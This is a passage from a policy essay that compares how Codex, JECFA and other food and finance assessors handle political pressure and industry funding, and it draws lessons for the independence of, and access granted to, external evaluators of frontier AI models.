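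Politicians can also influence the process without altering an assessment. The best example is the attempt to keep zilpaterol off JECFA's list, which failed more because of custom than any clear rule. A few months later, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a draft prepared for EU ministers, revived the idea by suggesting that Codex avoid new work or stop it early when consensus was clearly impossible. This would save JECFA some effort, but it would also let a large enough group of governments prevent an assessment they found inconvenient.

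Politics also enters through the scope of the questions put to JECFA. JECFA had no lung data for ractopamine at first because the veterinary drugs committee had not asked about lung. When China and Thailand later complained about organs that their people eat, they were therefore partly objecting to other governments' choices about what to ask, not to JECFA's toxicology.

### Declared reasons and scientific doubts

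The evidence is more mixed on whether governments admitted their real reasons, though with zilpaterol they mostly did. Thailand said in 2022 that it couldn't vote for the limits because its law prohibited the drug, and by 2023 hardly anyone disputed JECFA's assessment. BEUC, a European consumer group, still argued in 2022 that zilpaterol residues must be dangerous because residues of hormones, steroids and antibiotics were. The argument is weak because these are different kinds of drug and JECFA had assessed zilpaterol itself.

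The somatotropin case looks worse for the EU, because it led at Codex with a scientific gap that was not the reason for its law. According to a 2015 note from the Council's presidency, the EU bans the hormone because of concerns about animal welfare, especially mastitis. At Codex, though, the EU emphasized the lack of specific studies on antibiotic resistance, after JECFA had already considered the extra antibiotics and found no evidence of a higher risk to people. The EU did declare its main reason, since the presidency lists animal welfare among the EU's other arguments, along with the absence of any urgent need for a standard.

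Ractopamine falls in between. In 2012, the American delegation thought the opposition was mainly about consumers' concerns, not science. The draft for EU ministers cites both "persisting scientific uncertainty" and ethical concerns. The uncertainty was more than a pretext, because EFSA had published its criticism three years before the vote. But a better heart study probably would not have changed the EU's vote, since the EU forbids growth promoters as a class.

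A Codex rule meant to keep politics out of the science can in practice encourage governments to present political objections as scientific ones. The chairs wrote in 2022 that the policy aims behind the zilpaterol dispute were legitimate but did not count as "other legitimate factors", because countries had not agreed on them worldwide. Codex therefore won't accept a government's objection that its citizens think this is a bad way to treat cattle, but it must at least discuss a request for another study of residues.

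The Commission had been working on guidance for applying the rule, including a decision tree for chairs. Leprêtre reports that the Commission paused this work in 2023 until the chairs had more experience.

An AI standard-setter could avoid part of this by accepting more kinds of reasons for restricting a model. A government that wants to restrict a model because it fears unemployment should be able to say so and defend that choice, without having to claim that the model helps people make viruses. But accepting more reasons also makes it easier for governments to protect domestic companies from foreign competition, which is why Codex made its list of acceptable reasons narrow.

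### What the votes did to the standards

The EU and China both argue that voting damages Codex's credibility. They lost these votes, which is a reason to discount their argument somewhat. But the United States won in 2012 and still thought that adopting a standard by vote should be a rare exception.

The EU has proposed requiring at least a two-thirds majority whenever the Commission does vote. That would have changed every result:

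| Standard | Votes for and against | Share in favour | Votes needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef hormones, 1995 | 33–29 | 53% | 42 |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69–67 | 51% | 91 |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88–49 | 64% | 92 |

Under this rule, 46 votes would have blocked zilpaterol in 2023. The EU casts one vote for each member state present, so with all 27 present it would have needed only 19 more votes. The proposal would give Codex's standards broader support, but it would also make it much easier to leave a substance in the position of somatotropin.

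The size of the majority doesn't seem to explain the anger very well. China called the zilpaterol result a failure of Codex even though the limits had passed by a margin of 39 votes, compared with two for ractopamine. China objected to the Commission voting at all. The Third World Network, an advocacy group, says most of the negotiators who tied WTO law to Codex believed Codex adopted standards by consensus and were shocked to learn that it could vote.

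The 69–67 vote may have given the ractopamine limits the same legal standing as limits that nobody opposed. In the sardines case, the Appellate Body held that a standard could count as an international standard even if the body that adopted it had not done so by consensus. That ruling concerned technical rules, but Alemanno and Capodieci see good reasons to extend it to health measures.

The votes did not persuade the main opponents to open their markets. The EU had banned growth promoters before the Commission voted and kept its bans afterwards. This suggests that a contested standard has limited power over a large economy that is willing to accept sanctions for ignoring it, as the EU was in the hormone dispute. Pereira argues that WTO rulings have made it "virtually impossible" for national regulators to set stricter limits than Codex's. That may describe many countries' legal position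 fairly well, but the EU's bans show that it overstates what happens in practice. Smaller countries that can't afford sanctions probably have much less freedom to set stricter limits.

Refusing to vote also has drawbacks. Somatotropin's supporters got neither a standard nor a reason that JECFA could investigate and resolve, and countries that wanted to rely on an international limit had none. Twenty years of this probably did no more for Codex's authority than losing a vote would have.

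### How unusual these cases are

Ractopamine, zilpaterol, somatotropin and the five beef hormones are all used to promote growth or increase milk production in livestock, a practice Europe and the United States were already disputing before the WTO existed. These eight substances are about 7% of the 115 veterinary drugs that JECFA has evaluated, and a tiny share of all its work, which also covers additives and flavourings. At the session that voted on zilpaterol, the Commission adopted 498 new texts, according to FAO (2023), and only three of them were the zilpaterol limits for muscle, liver and kidney.

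These disputes are not a reliable basis for estimating how often politics interferes. Counting the other 495 texts as successes for separation would also be a mistake, because most of them set technical limits that few governments had a strong reason to oppose, and a merged body would probably have adopted them too.

Case histories are also biased towards open conflict. Pereira notes that delegates have usually dealt with the controversial issues in committee, leaving very little to discuss when a standard reaches the Commission. If a government quietly persuades a committee to ask JECFA a narrower question, or not to ask at all, no well-known vote records it. The ideal comparison would be to rerun the ractopamine dispute with a single body both assessing the risk and setting the standard, which is impossible.

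### Why governments bothered to fight

Although no government had to adopt the Codex limits, governments fought over them for years because they carried weight at the WTO. *International Standards for Regulatory Deference Relating to National Food Control Systems* (Wearne, Hinder and Heilandt, 2024) describes broad agreement among informed commentators that Codex standards have become binding in practice. Wearne chaired the Commission during the final zilpaterol votes. Consumer groups understood this in 1999, when they welcomed the failure to agree on somatotropin because it left governments freer to decide for themselves.

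International AI thresholds have no such treaty backing. The EU can enforce its own rules on developers that sell there, but no treaty presumes that a country's AI rules are lawful if they match an international threshold, or lets another country challenge them if they don't. If an international body modeled on Codex published a threshold for AI help with biological weapons, a government could ignore it without facing a trade case or sanctions. Such a body might find it easier than Codex to keep science and politics apart, but only because governments would have little reason to care what it decided.

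## Whether the source of money changes what assessors find

The Codex disputes tested how well JECFA withstood pressure from governments. Researchers have measured the effect of company money more directly, by comparing reports from assessors paid by the company they assess with reports from assessors paid by someone else. The best evidence comes from Indian factories, bond markets and drug research, not from food or AI.

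### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons each year, measures the pollutants in the factory's waste water and smoke, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Originally, the factory chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

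The original system had formal safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could delist it for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

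The trial covered 473 factories, most of them textile plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a full audit and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
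4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories stayed in the original system. Near the end of the trial, the researchers sent the college staff to some of those factories too, so they could check the auditors' reports in both groups.

In the original system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the college staff found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just under the limit, while the college staff found 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

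Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time. When working under the new rules, they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit, so more honest firms joining the trial can't fully explain the improvement.

The factories also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the four researchers' own research network. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator rarely threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit, but it took its most severe actions in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Factories seem to have cut pollution when they expected the regulator to act on an honest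 report.

The size of this reduction is less certain than the drop in false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the original system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrank the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

#### Which of the four changes mattered

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it doesn't show that paying auditors from a central pool would have worked by itself. Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would. If factories could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones whoever paid the fee. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers.

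The evidence about the bonus for accuracy is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so something else could have caused the jump.

The new system did not end false reporting either. Auditors still reported 39% of factories as just under the particle limit, while repeat measurements found 14% in that range. The trial lasted only two years, and college staff might eventually start colluding with the auditors they check.

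Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with factories, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. Factories still pay for their audits, at a fixed price, but they no longer decide who receives the money. A similar arrangement may be practical for AI, although nobody has evaluated the 2015 version as carefully as the trial.

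### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge investors for its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. Both agencies often rated the same bond, so researchers could compare ratings paid for by investors with ratings paid for by issuers.

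Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P was charging investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The increase saved issuers about $51,000 a year in interest, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

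S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fees had made S&P more generous. But nobody randomly assigned S&P's business model, and the higher ratings may have been more accurate.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports the second interpretation. It found that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. On this view, S&P's higher ratings were better informed. An issuer that pays for a rating may tell the agency more about its finances, and that information may have been most useful for the bonds with the most at stake.

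Both explanations could be partly true, since an agency can learn more from its client and still rate it a little too generously. Later research by Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that at one rating agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings of complex debt judged it more accurately than the more business-oriented staff who issued the ratings. This difference is harder to explain by access to information, because both teams worked for the same agency and could probably see much of the same information.

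The bond evidence matters for AI because an evaluator that works closely with a developer also learns more. An outsider might be impartial and still miss a danger that an embedded evaluator would find. The aim is to keep the evaluator's access without letting the developer reward a favourable report.

### Company-funded drug research

There is much more evidence from medicine, but its design is weaker because it compares different studies with different funders. In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The review combined 75 papers, each comparing industry-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders.

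Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If 100 of 200 independently funded studies favoured a drug, about 127 of 200 industry-funded ones would. Industry-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

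The usual checks for bad methods did not explain the difference. Industry-funded studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. A careful reader could therefore find nothing wrong with an industry-funded study's methods and still form too favourable a view of the drug.

Companies may influence results through the questions they choose to study. A company could test its drug against too low a dose of a rival's drug and do everything else properly. Companies may also pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look promising, in which case some of the difference in results would reflect the drugs themselves. Cochrane concludes that there is an industry bias, but comparing studies by funder can't fully separate these explanations.

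Conclusions also matched results less often in industry-funded studies, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. An assessor can deal with this by reading the data instead of the conclusions, but that does not help with the more serious problem of unfavourable data that nobody collected.

This matters for JECFA even though it takes no money from food companies, because those companies supply many of the toxicity studies it reads. If their money affects toxicology as it seems to affect drug research, the evidence could bias even an independent committee's conclusions. But the review did not cover food additives, and it contains little evidence on safety findings, which are the closest to JECFA's work. Only four papers compared results on harm, and their combined confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

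AI developers have a similar say over what evaluators examine, so an evaluator could report its results honestly and still give a misleading picture of a model's abilities.

### Who judges American food additives

The United States lets companies decide for themselves that many food ingredients are safe. Congress created this exemption in 1958 for substances that are "generally recognized as safe". It was meant for common ingredients such as oil and vinegar, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013). Companies have since used it for a wide variety of chemicals. They do not have to tell the FDA, although some do.

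*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) recorded who had judged each additive safe in all 451 voluntary notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012.

| Who made the safety decision | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 101 | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose | 60 | 13.3% |
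| An expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultant chose | 290 | 64.3% |
| A standing panel that a third party chose | 0 | 0% |

JECFA is closest to the last row, which had no cases at all.

The expert panels averaged 3.5 members. At least one of the same ten people sat on 225 of the 290 panels, and one person sat on 128. A consultant who wants to join the next panel has a reason not to become known for rejecting additives. The repeat appointments may also reflect expertise. A critic quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* said that people should be pleased that such a distinguished toxicologist had taken part so often.

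The study can't show which explanation is right, because it measured conflicts of interest and not their effects. Neltner and colleagues did not check whether any of the 451 decisions was wrong, and they state that their results do not prove the conflicts compromised the process. On whether money changes findings, their evidence is much weaker than that from the Gujarat trial, but it is very good evidence of what happens when companies may choose their own assessors. None of the manufacturers in the study used a panel that someone else had chosen.

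The notices also leave out safety decisions that companies never reported to the FDA. The researchers estimated that manufacturers had cleared about 1,000 substances this way. In the whole period, they found only one occasion when the agency sought a safety decision it hadn't received. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young drinkers, it asked four makers of alcoholic drinks containing caffeine whether they had judged caffeine safe for that use, and none of them had.

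*Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023), a later paper by two of the same researchers and a colleague, reports that the conflicts persist and again calls for companies to notify the FDA of every decision. In August 2026 the agency proposed such a rule, according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026). Companies would also have to provide more information about chemicals they had declared safe themselves, according to Zimmerman's *FDA lays out plan to close ingredients ‘loophole’ targeted by RFK Jr* (2026). Notification would help the agency spot doubtful decisions, but it wouldn't by itself stop companies from choosing the experts.

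### The 2023 review of aspartame

Companies don't choose JECFA's members, but critics have still accused it of being too close to industry. The best-known recent case is its 2023 review of aspartame. That summer, IARC, WHO's cancer agency, classified the sweetener as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", while JECFA left its acceptable daily intake unchanged. Some critics took the difference as a sign that one of the panels had yielded to the soft drink industry.

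#### Why both panels could be right

IARC judged hazard and JECFA judged risk, so their verdicts are compatible. The panels also described much of the evidence in similar terms. IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023) explains that IARC relied mainly on three studies linking artificially sweetened drinks to liver cancer. IARC's experts could not rule out that the link was due to chance, bias or other differences between the people who drank them and those who did not. Under IARC's rules, "limited" evidence in humans is enough for the "possibly carcinogenic" category. JECFA has no such category, and it called the evidence "not convincing".

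Both panels also had doubts about the rat and mouse studies in which Soffritti and colleagues found cancers. For example, IARC's experts noted that some of the analyses did not account for the tendency of littermates to respond alike. That omission can make a harmless substance look dangerous if a few litters are genetically prone to tumours.

However, the panels disagreed about the evidence for how aspartame might cause harm. IARC's experts found consistent evidence from laboratory experiments that aspartame causes oxidative stress, a type of chemical damage to cells that many carcinogens cause. JECFA found no convincing evidence of any way aspartame could cause harm. The two verdicts would also be compatible even if JECFA had set its ADI too high.

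#### The charge against the panel

U.S. Right to Know's *Did a Coca-Cola front group sway a WHO review of aspartame?* argues that JECFA members' conflicts of interest may explain the difference. U.S. Right to Know, which investigates the food industry, reported that at least six of the 13 members, including the chair and vice-chair, had ties to the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI). It concluded that JECFA's findings on aspartame "are not credible".

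A Coca-Cola executive founded ILSI, a non-profit organisation, in 1978. It says its purpose is to provide science that improves health, and that it does not lobby. In *Pushing partnerships*, Steele, Ruskin and Stuckler (2020) give good reasons for suspicion. They studied about 15,000 pages of documents, mostly emails, obtained from four American universities under freedom of information laws. In 2015, member companies provided $11.6 million of ILSI's $17.7 million income. Coca-Cola also gave more than $300,000 a year in 2014 and 2015 for two programmes, one of which managed ILSI's dealings with WHO and FAO.

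The emails show why an outsider might find an ILSI connection hard to interpret. In one exchange, a professor told a Monsanto scientist that an ILSI article should have academic authors to be credible and "needs to be distanced from industry". The researchers concluded that industry influenced some of ILSI's activities. But they had requested the emails of people with known industry connections, so the documents can't show how typical such behaviour was. Ruskin, one of the three researchers, also runs U.S. Right to Know, so the paper and the charge against JECFA don't come from independent sources.

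The evidence about the six panel members is thinner than the evidence about ILSI. According to U.S. Right to Know, five had formerly belonged to ILSI committees, panels or expert groups, and one had been a trustee of an ILSI institute. The group does not say when these ties ended or whether ILSI paid any of the six.

WHO rejected the charge. A spokesperson said that experts must declare their interests for the previous four years, and that the experts in question had not worked with ILSI for more than ten years (Broadbent 2023, *WHO defends aspartame panel allegedly linked to Coca Cola-affiliated group*).

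If that is correct, all six complied with WHO's four-year rule, and even a ten-year rule would not have excluded them. The journal *PNAS* also uses a four-year period for its authors, so WHO's rule is not unusually lax. But the spokesperson gave no dates for individual experts. WHO could have settled this part of the argument by publishing what each expert did for ILSI and when that work ended.

#### What is known about bias

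None of this shows that the six members changed JECFA's conclusion. Testing that would require comparing their judgements with those of the other seven members, but JECFA publishes only a collective conclusion. The IARC review is some evidence that they did not change it, because 25 experts on a different panel found similar weaknesses in the studies that reported cancer. The two reviews were not completely independent, since three JECFA members attended the IARC meeting as observers.

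U.S. Right to Know has a better point about a third document, WHO's May 2023 advice against using sweeteners to control weight. WHO gave this advice partly because long-term use might increase the risk of diabetes and heart disease. Two months later, JECFA decided that the evidence linking aspartame to diabetes and stroke was not convincing. The conclusions may differ because WHO's advice was conditional and covered sweeteners in general, and weaker evidence can justify telling people to avoid a product that does not help them. But JECFA's members had to judge how much proof to require, and ties to industry could influence such a judgement without anyone being dishonest.

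Industry may have more influence through the studies than through the panel. DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry*, searched the 619 aspartame studies in IARC's review for disclosed ties to companies. They found that 6% had industry funding and 14% had some tie to industry, which could be as minor as a company supplying materials. The true figures are probably higher, because researchers do not always disclose their ties. JECFA also read unpublished reports from companies, so industry's share of its evidence was probably larger still. The paper did not examine whether the industry-funded studies were more favourable to aspartame.

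### The chair of the glyphosate panel

The case of Alan Boobis, a British toxicologist, is more troubling than the charge about aspartame. In May 2016 he chaired the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues, which does roughly for pesticides what JECFA does for additives. The panel concluded that glyphosate, the weedkiller Monsanto sold as Roundup, was unlikely to cause cancer in people through their diet. Boobis also chaired ILSI's board of trustees at the time.

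ILSI had received money from companies with a direct interest in the answer. According to Steele and colleagues, Monsanto gave it $500,000 in 2012, and CropLife International, which represents pesticide makers, gave it $528,500. Boobis said his ILSI positions were unpaid.

That defence is relevant, but it doesn't remove the conflict. A board chair has a responsibility to the organisation, and ILSI would have found it harder to raise money from pesticide makers if its chair had led a panel that condemned their best-known product. A longer look-back period would have made no difference, because the tie was current. The question was whether FAO and WHO should have treated a senior but unpaid role in an industry-funded body as a reason to choose someone else.

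The case still does not show that the panel reached the wrong answer. IARC had classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, but that was again a judgement about hazard, and the FAO/WHO panel was assessing the risk from residues in food. Boobis was only one member of the panel. But FAO and WHO could easily have avoided the doubt by appointing another chair and asking Boobis to answer the panel's questions as an outside expert. Because they did not, people who distrusted the conclusion had a reason to dismiss it without looking at the evidence.

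### What carries over to AI evaluators

There may be no comparable measurement for AI evaluators. Gyges and Bak-Coleman argue from particular donations, jobs and friendships, while METR's critical reviews of Anthropic are evidence against their view. None of this evidence compares how evaluators judge the same model when different people pay them.

Researchers could run such a comparison by training a hidden dangerous ability into some test models, so that they knew the right answers, and randomly deciding whether the developer or a common fund hired each evaluator. If the effect were as large as in Gujarat, where false reports fell from 29% to about 5%, a simple trial would need roughly 40 independent assessments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect like the one in drug research, for instance a rise in favourable results from 50% to 63.5%, would require about 210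 in each group. The smaller trial might be feasible, but there are probably too few qualified evaluators for the larger one.

Until someone runs a trial like this, the best available evidence comes from other fields, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

Developers choose their embedded evaluators, as factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors. Limits on how long an auditor could serve and the threat of losing certification did not keep those auditors honest, which is a reason not to rely mainly on similar rules for AI. The Gujarat case also suggests that refusing a developer's money, as METR does, solves only part of the problem, because the developer can still decide whom to invite back.

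Reputation probably makes AI evaluators more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, but that is not a good reason to let developers choose their evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of little-known audit firms that competed on price. Only a few organisations evaluate frontier models, and journalists and rival researchers read their reports. Duflo and colleagues think that reputation can give assessors better incentives in a concentrated market, but they add that recent American history suggests it is not enough without oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

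Repeating a test should be easier in AI in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day. But the college staff in Gujarat could turn up unannounced and take their own readings, whereas a second AI team would need the developer's permission unless a law or contract gave it access.

The pollution limits were numbers, so a repeat measurement could show that an auditor had reported a factory as clean when it was not. Repeating the test would also work for the 32-step practice attack, where two teams can compare success rates. It would work less well for Anthropic's "compelling argument" that a model is safe, because two evaluators could disagree about such an argument without either being biased.

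More honest reports reduced pollution mainly at the factories that had reason to fear severe penalties. Most AI evaluators report to the developer and the public, and few authorities outside the European Union could act on their findings. Better incentives for evaluators might therefore make reports more accurate without changing developers' behavior much.

In the trial and the statistical studies, the companies that paid nearly always wanted a favourable answer, whereas the donors behind AI evaluators could push a finding either way. The studies also did not measure the effects of free computing, donations from developers' employees or the hope of a job at a developer. This evidence strongly supports stopping developers from choosing and paying their own assessors, but it doesn't show how many free tokens an evaluator can safely accept.

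## Whether assessors can get adequate evidence in time

Even an assessor that no developer chose or paid would need evidence to assess. JECFA's method suits food additives because companies submit studies done to a known standard, toxicologists can relate a dose to a harm, and CCFA has to wait until JECFA has finished. AI evaluators are worse off on all three counts, but unlike JECFA, they can run experiments themselves.

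### Why JECFA can use companies' studies

In the 1970s, US officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing firms, had fabricated safety data. The FDA responded in 1978 with rules called Good Laboratory Practice. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on an international version in 1981.

Under these rules, a laboratory writes its plan before a study starts and names one person responsible for the study. A separate quality unit checks the work. The laboratory keeps the raw data and specimens, and government inspectors visit from time to time.

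OECD guidelines also specify much of the study design. A cancer study in rats normally needs at least 50 males and 50 females per group, at least three doses plus an untreated group, and about two years. For a new additive, JECFA also looks for tests of DNA damage, studies of reproduction, data on how the body breaks the substance down, and details of how companies will make and use it. If the evidence is inadequate, JECFA can decline to set an ADI, so a company that wants to sell the additive has a strong reason to pay for the missing study.

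Good Laboratory Practice makes it harder to invent results, but it doesn't stop a company from asking only convenient questions. It can also favour industry evidence. Many university laboratories don't follow the rules, partly because compliance is expensive, so a committee that prefers compliant studies will tend to prefer company-funded studies.

AI has no real equivalent, even one with these faults. No government routinely inspects developers' test teams, and no agreed guideline sets how many attempts a test needs or what software the model should have during it. Outside the EU, a developer that skips a test can usually release the model anyway.

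### What an evaluator may see

AI evaluators can partly make up for this by running their own tests, but they need the developer's permission, and the quality of a test depends heavily on what the developer lets them use. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access, which they believe match three phrases that the EU's Code of Practice uses to explain, but not define, "appropriate" access.

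| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information about the model | When it might be enough | Phrase in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | See all of the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

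At AL2, an evaluator might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing it, but one who can see the probabilities could detect it without thousands of attempts. At AL3, the evaluator could also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, to find out what it can do when its safety training fails.

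The last condition for AL3 matters most for anyone who wants to copy Codex. A release that has to wait for the assessors depends on their result by definition, so an AI version of JECFA would routinely need something close to AL3. Most evaluators have had much less. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often get only AL1-style access to the model, with little information they can verify.

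Developers reasonably object that an evaluator with deeper access could leak trade secrets, and even a model's word probabilities can help an outsider work out its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage this risk with temporary accounts, rooms on their own premises and other precautions that auditors use elsewhere. That seems right for most kinds of access, but less convincing for copies of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them has the whole model.

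#### The EU's power to demand access

In the EU, a public authority can overrule the developer. The European Commission published draft rules on access in March 2026 and adopted them in July. They came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials who are evaluating a general-purpose model ask for its source code and weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it is running. They may also ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. The developer must meet a deadline and may not impose limits that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Officials can also make the developer switch off the logs that would show what they were testing.

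If the European Commission appoints outside experts, the developer may object that they are not independent or qualified, but it cannot veto them. This puts the experts in a much stronger position than Transluce at OpenAI, where the company approves the individual staff.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the access powers but found several gaps in the draft. It did not require experts to declare their interests, though the final version does. The draft also did not set a length for evaluations, and the final rules on access don't either. Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test a model without its safeguards. The final version doesn't state this right, but a developer that refused such a test would probably struggle to argue that it wasn't impeding the evaluation.

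Officials judging an expert's independence must look at contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. EFSA asks its food experts about the previous five years. Uuk would nevertheless let people come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because qualified candidates are so scarce, and tighten the rules after that. He would also bar experts from taking a job with a developer for a year after their appointment, which seems easier to defend than a long look-back period in such a small field.

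Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, just before the powers took effect, that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people. JECFA can use a small committee because companies have already done the experiments. An office that has to run its own tests on every important model needs far more staff or a good list of outside experts. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise the AI Office on embedded evaluations, so officials seem to be considering outside experts too.

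#### How much an audit can assure

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence readers should have in the evaluators' conclusion. This scale is separate from access, which describes what evaluators get to use.

AAL-1 matches current best practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and the conclusions mainly cover one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and examines the whole company, including how it protects its models and uses them internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

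JECFA doesn't rule out deception on its own either. It reads what sponsors submit, while government inspectors check whether the laboratories follow the rules. The nearest equivalent in *Frontier AI Auditing* is a proposed "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It is based on the body that oversees American accounting firms. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so it is to their credit that the paper proposes a body that could punish their employers.

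#### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that evaluation results are useful now that developers have promised to give evaluators access. An evaluator with access to every company file can still report a number that doesn't support the conclusion people draw from it.

OpenAI sensibly suggests that a good report states what claim the evaluation was meant to test and gives evidence that the result is valid. The claim might be about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, or how it compares with another model. Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts at the 32-step attack are good evidence of what the model can do, but they don't show whether Anthropic's safeguards would stop a customer from trying the same attack.

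Readers can make the opposite mistake by reading too much into a reassuring result. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested and whether the two match. It found that people often use a respected set of science questions to support inflated claims about a model's ability to reason. If a developer says that its model "cannot help with a biological attack" because the model failed a written exam, the claim and the test don't match, since the exam didn't cover help with laboratory work.

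### Why a test score is not a dose

Even a well-designed and honestly reported test of an AI model lacks something that toxicologists take for granted. In an invented experiment, researchers give groups of 50 rats different amounts of a substance:

| Daily dose | Rats with liver damage |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| 10 mg per kg | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| 50 mg per kg | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| 250 mg per kg | 20 of 50 (40%) |

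Suppose the toxicologists want the dose that adds 10 percentage points to the untreated rate, taking it from 4% to 14%. It must lie between 10 and 50 milligrams, and a straight line between those two points gives:

10 + (14 − 6) ÷ (16 − 6) × 40 = 42 mg per kg

A real assessment would fit a curve to the data and use the cautious end of the estimate, but the reasoning is the same. More of the substance does more harm, and the researchers can estimate how much more. They can then compare 42 milligrams with the amount people eat.

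For AI, the left-hand column could hold a model's score on a virology exam, but nobody knows what to write in the right-hand one. A model that scores 90% might be no more dangerous than one that scores 45%, if attackers fail at the laboratory work even with the model's help, or far more dangerous, if they lacked only the knowledge it provides. Researchers can't fill in the right-hand column by experiment, because nobody may run a trial in which some groups cause epidemics.

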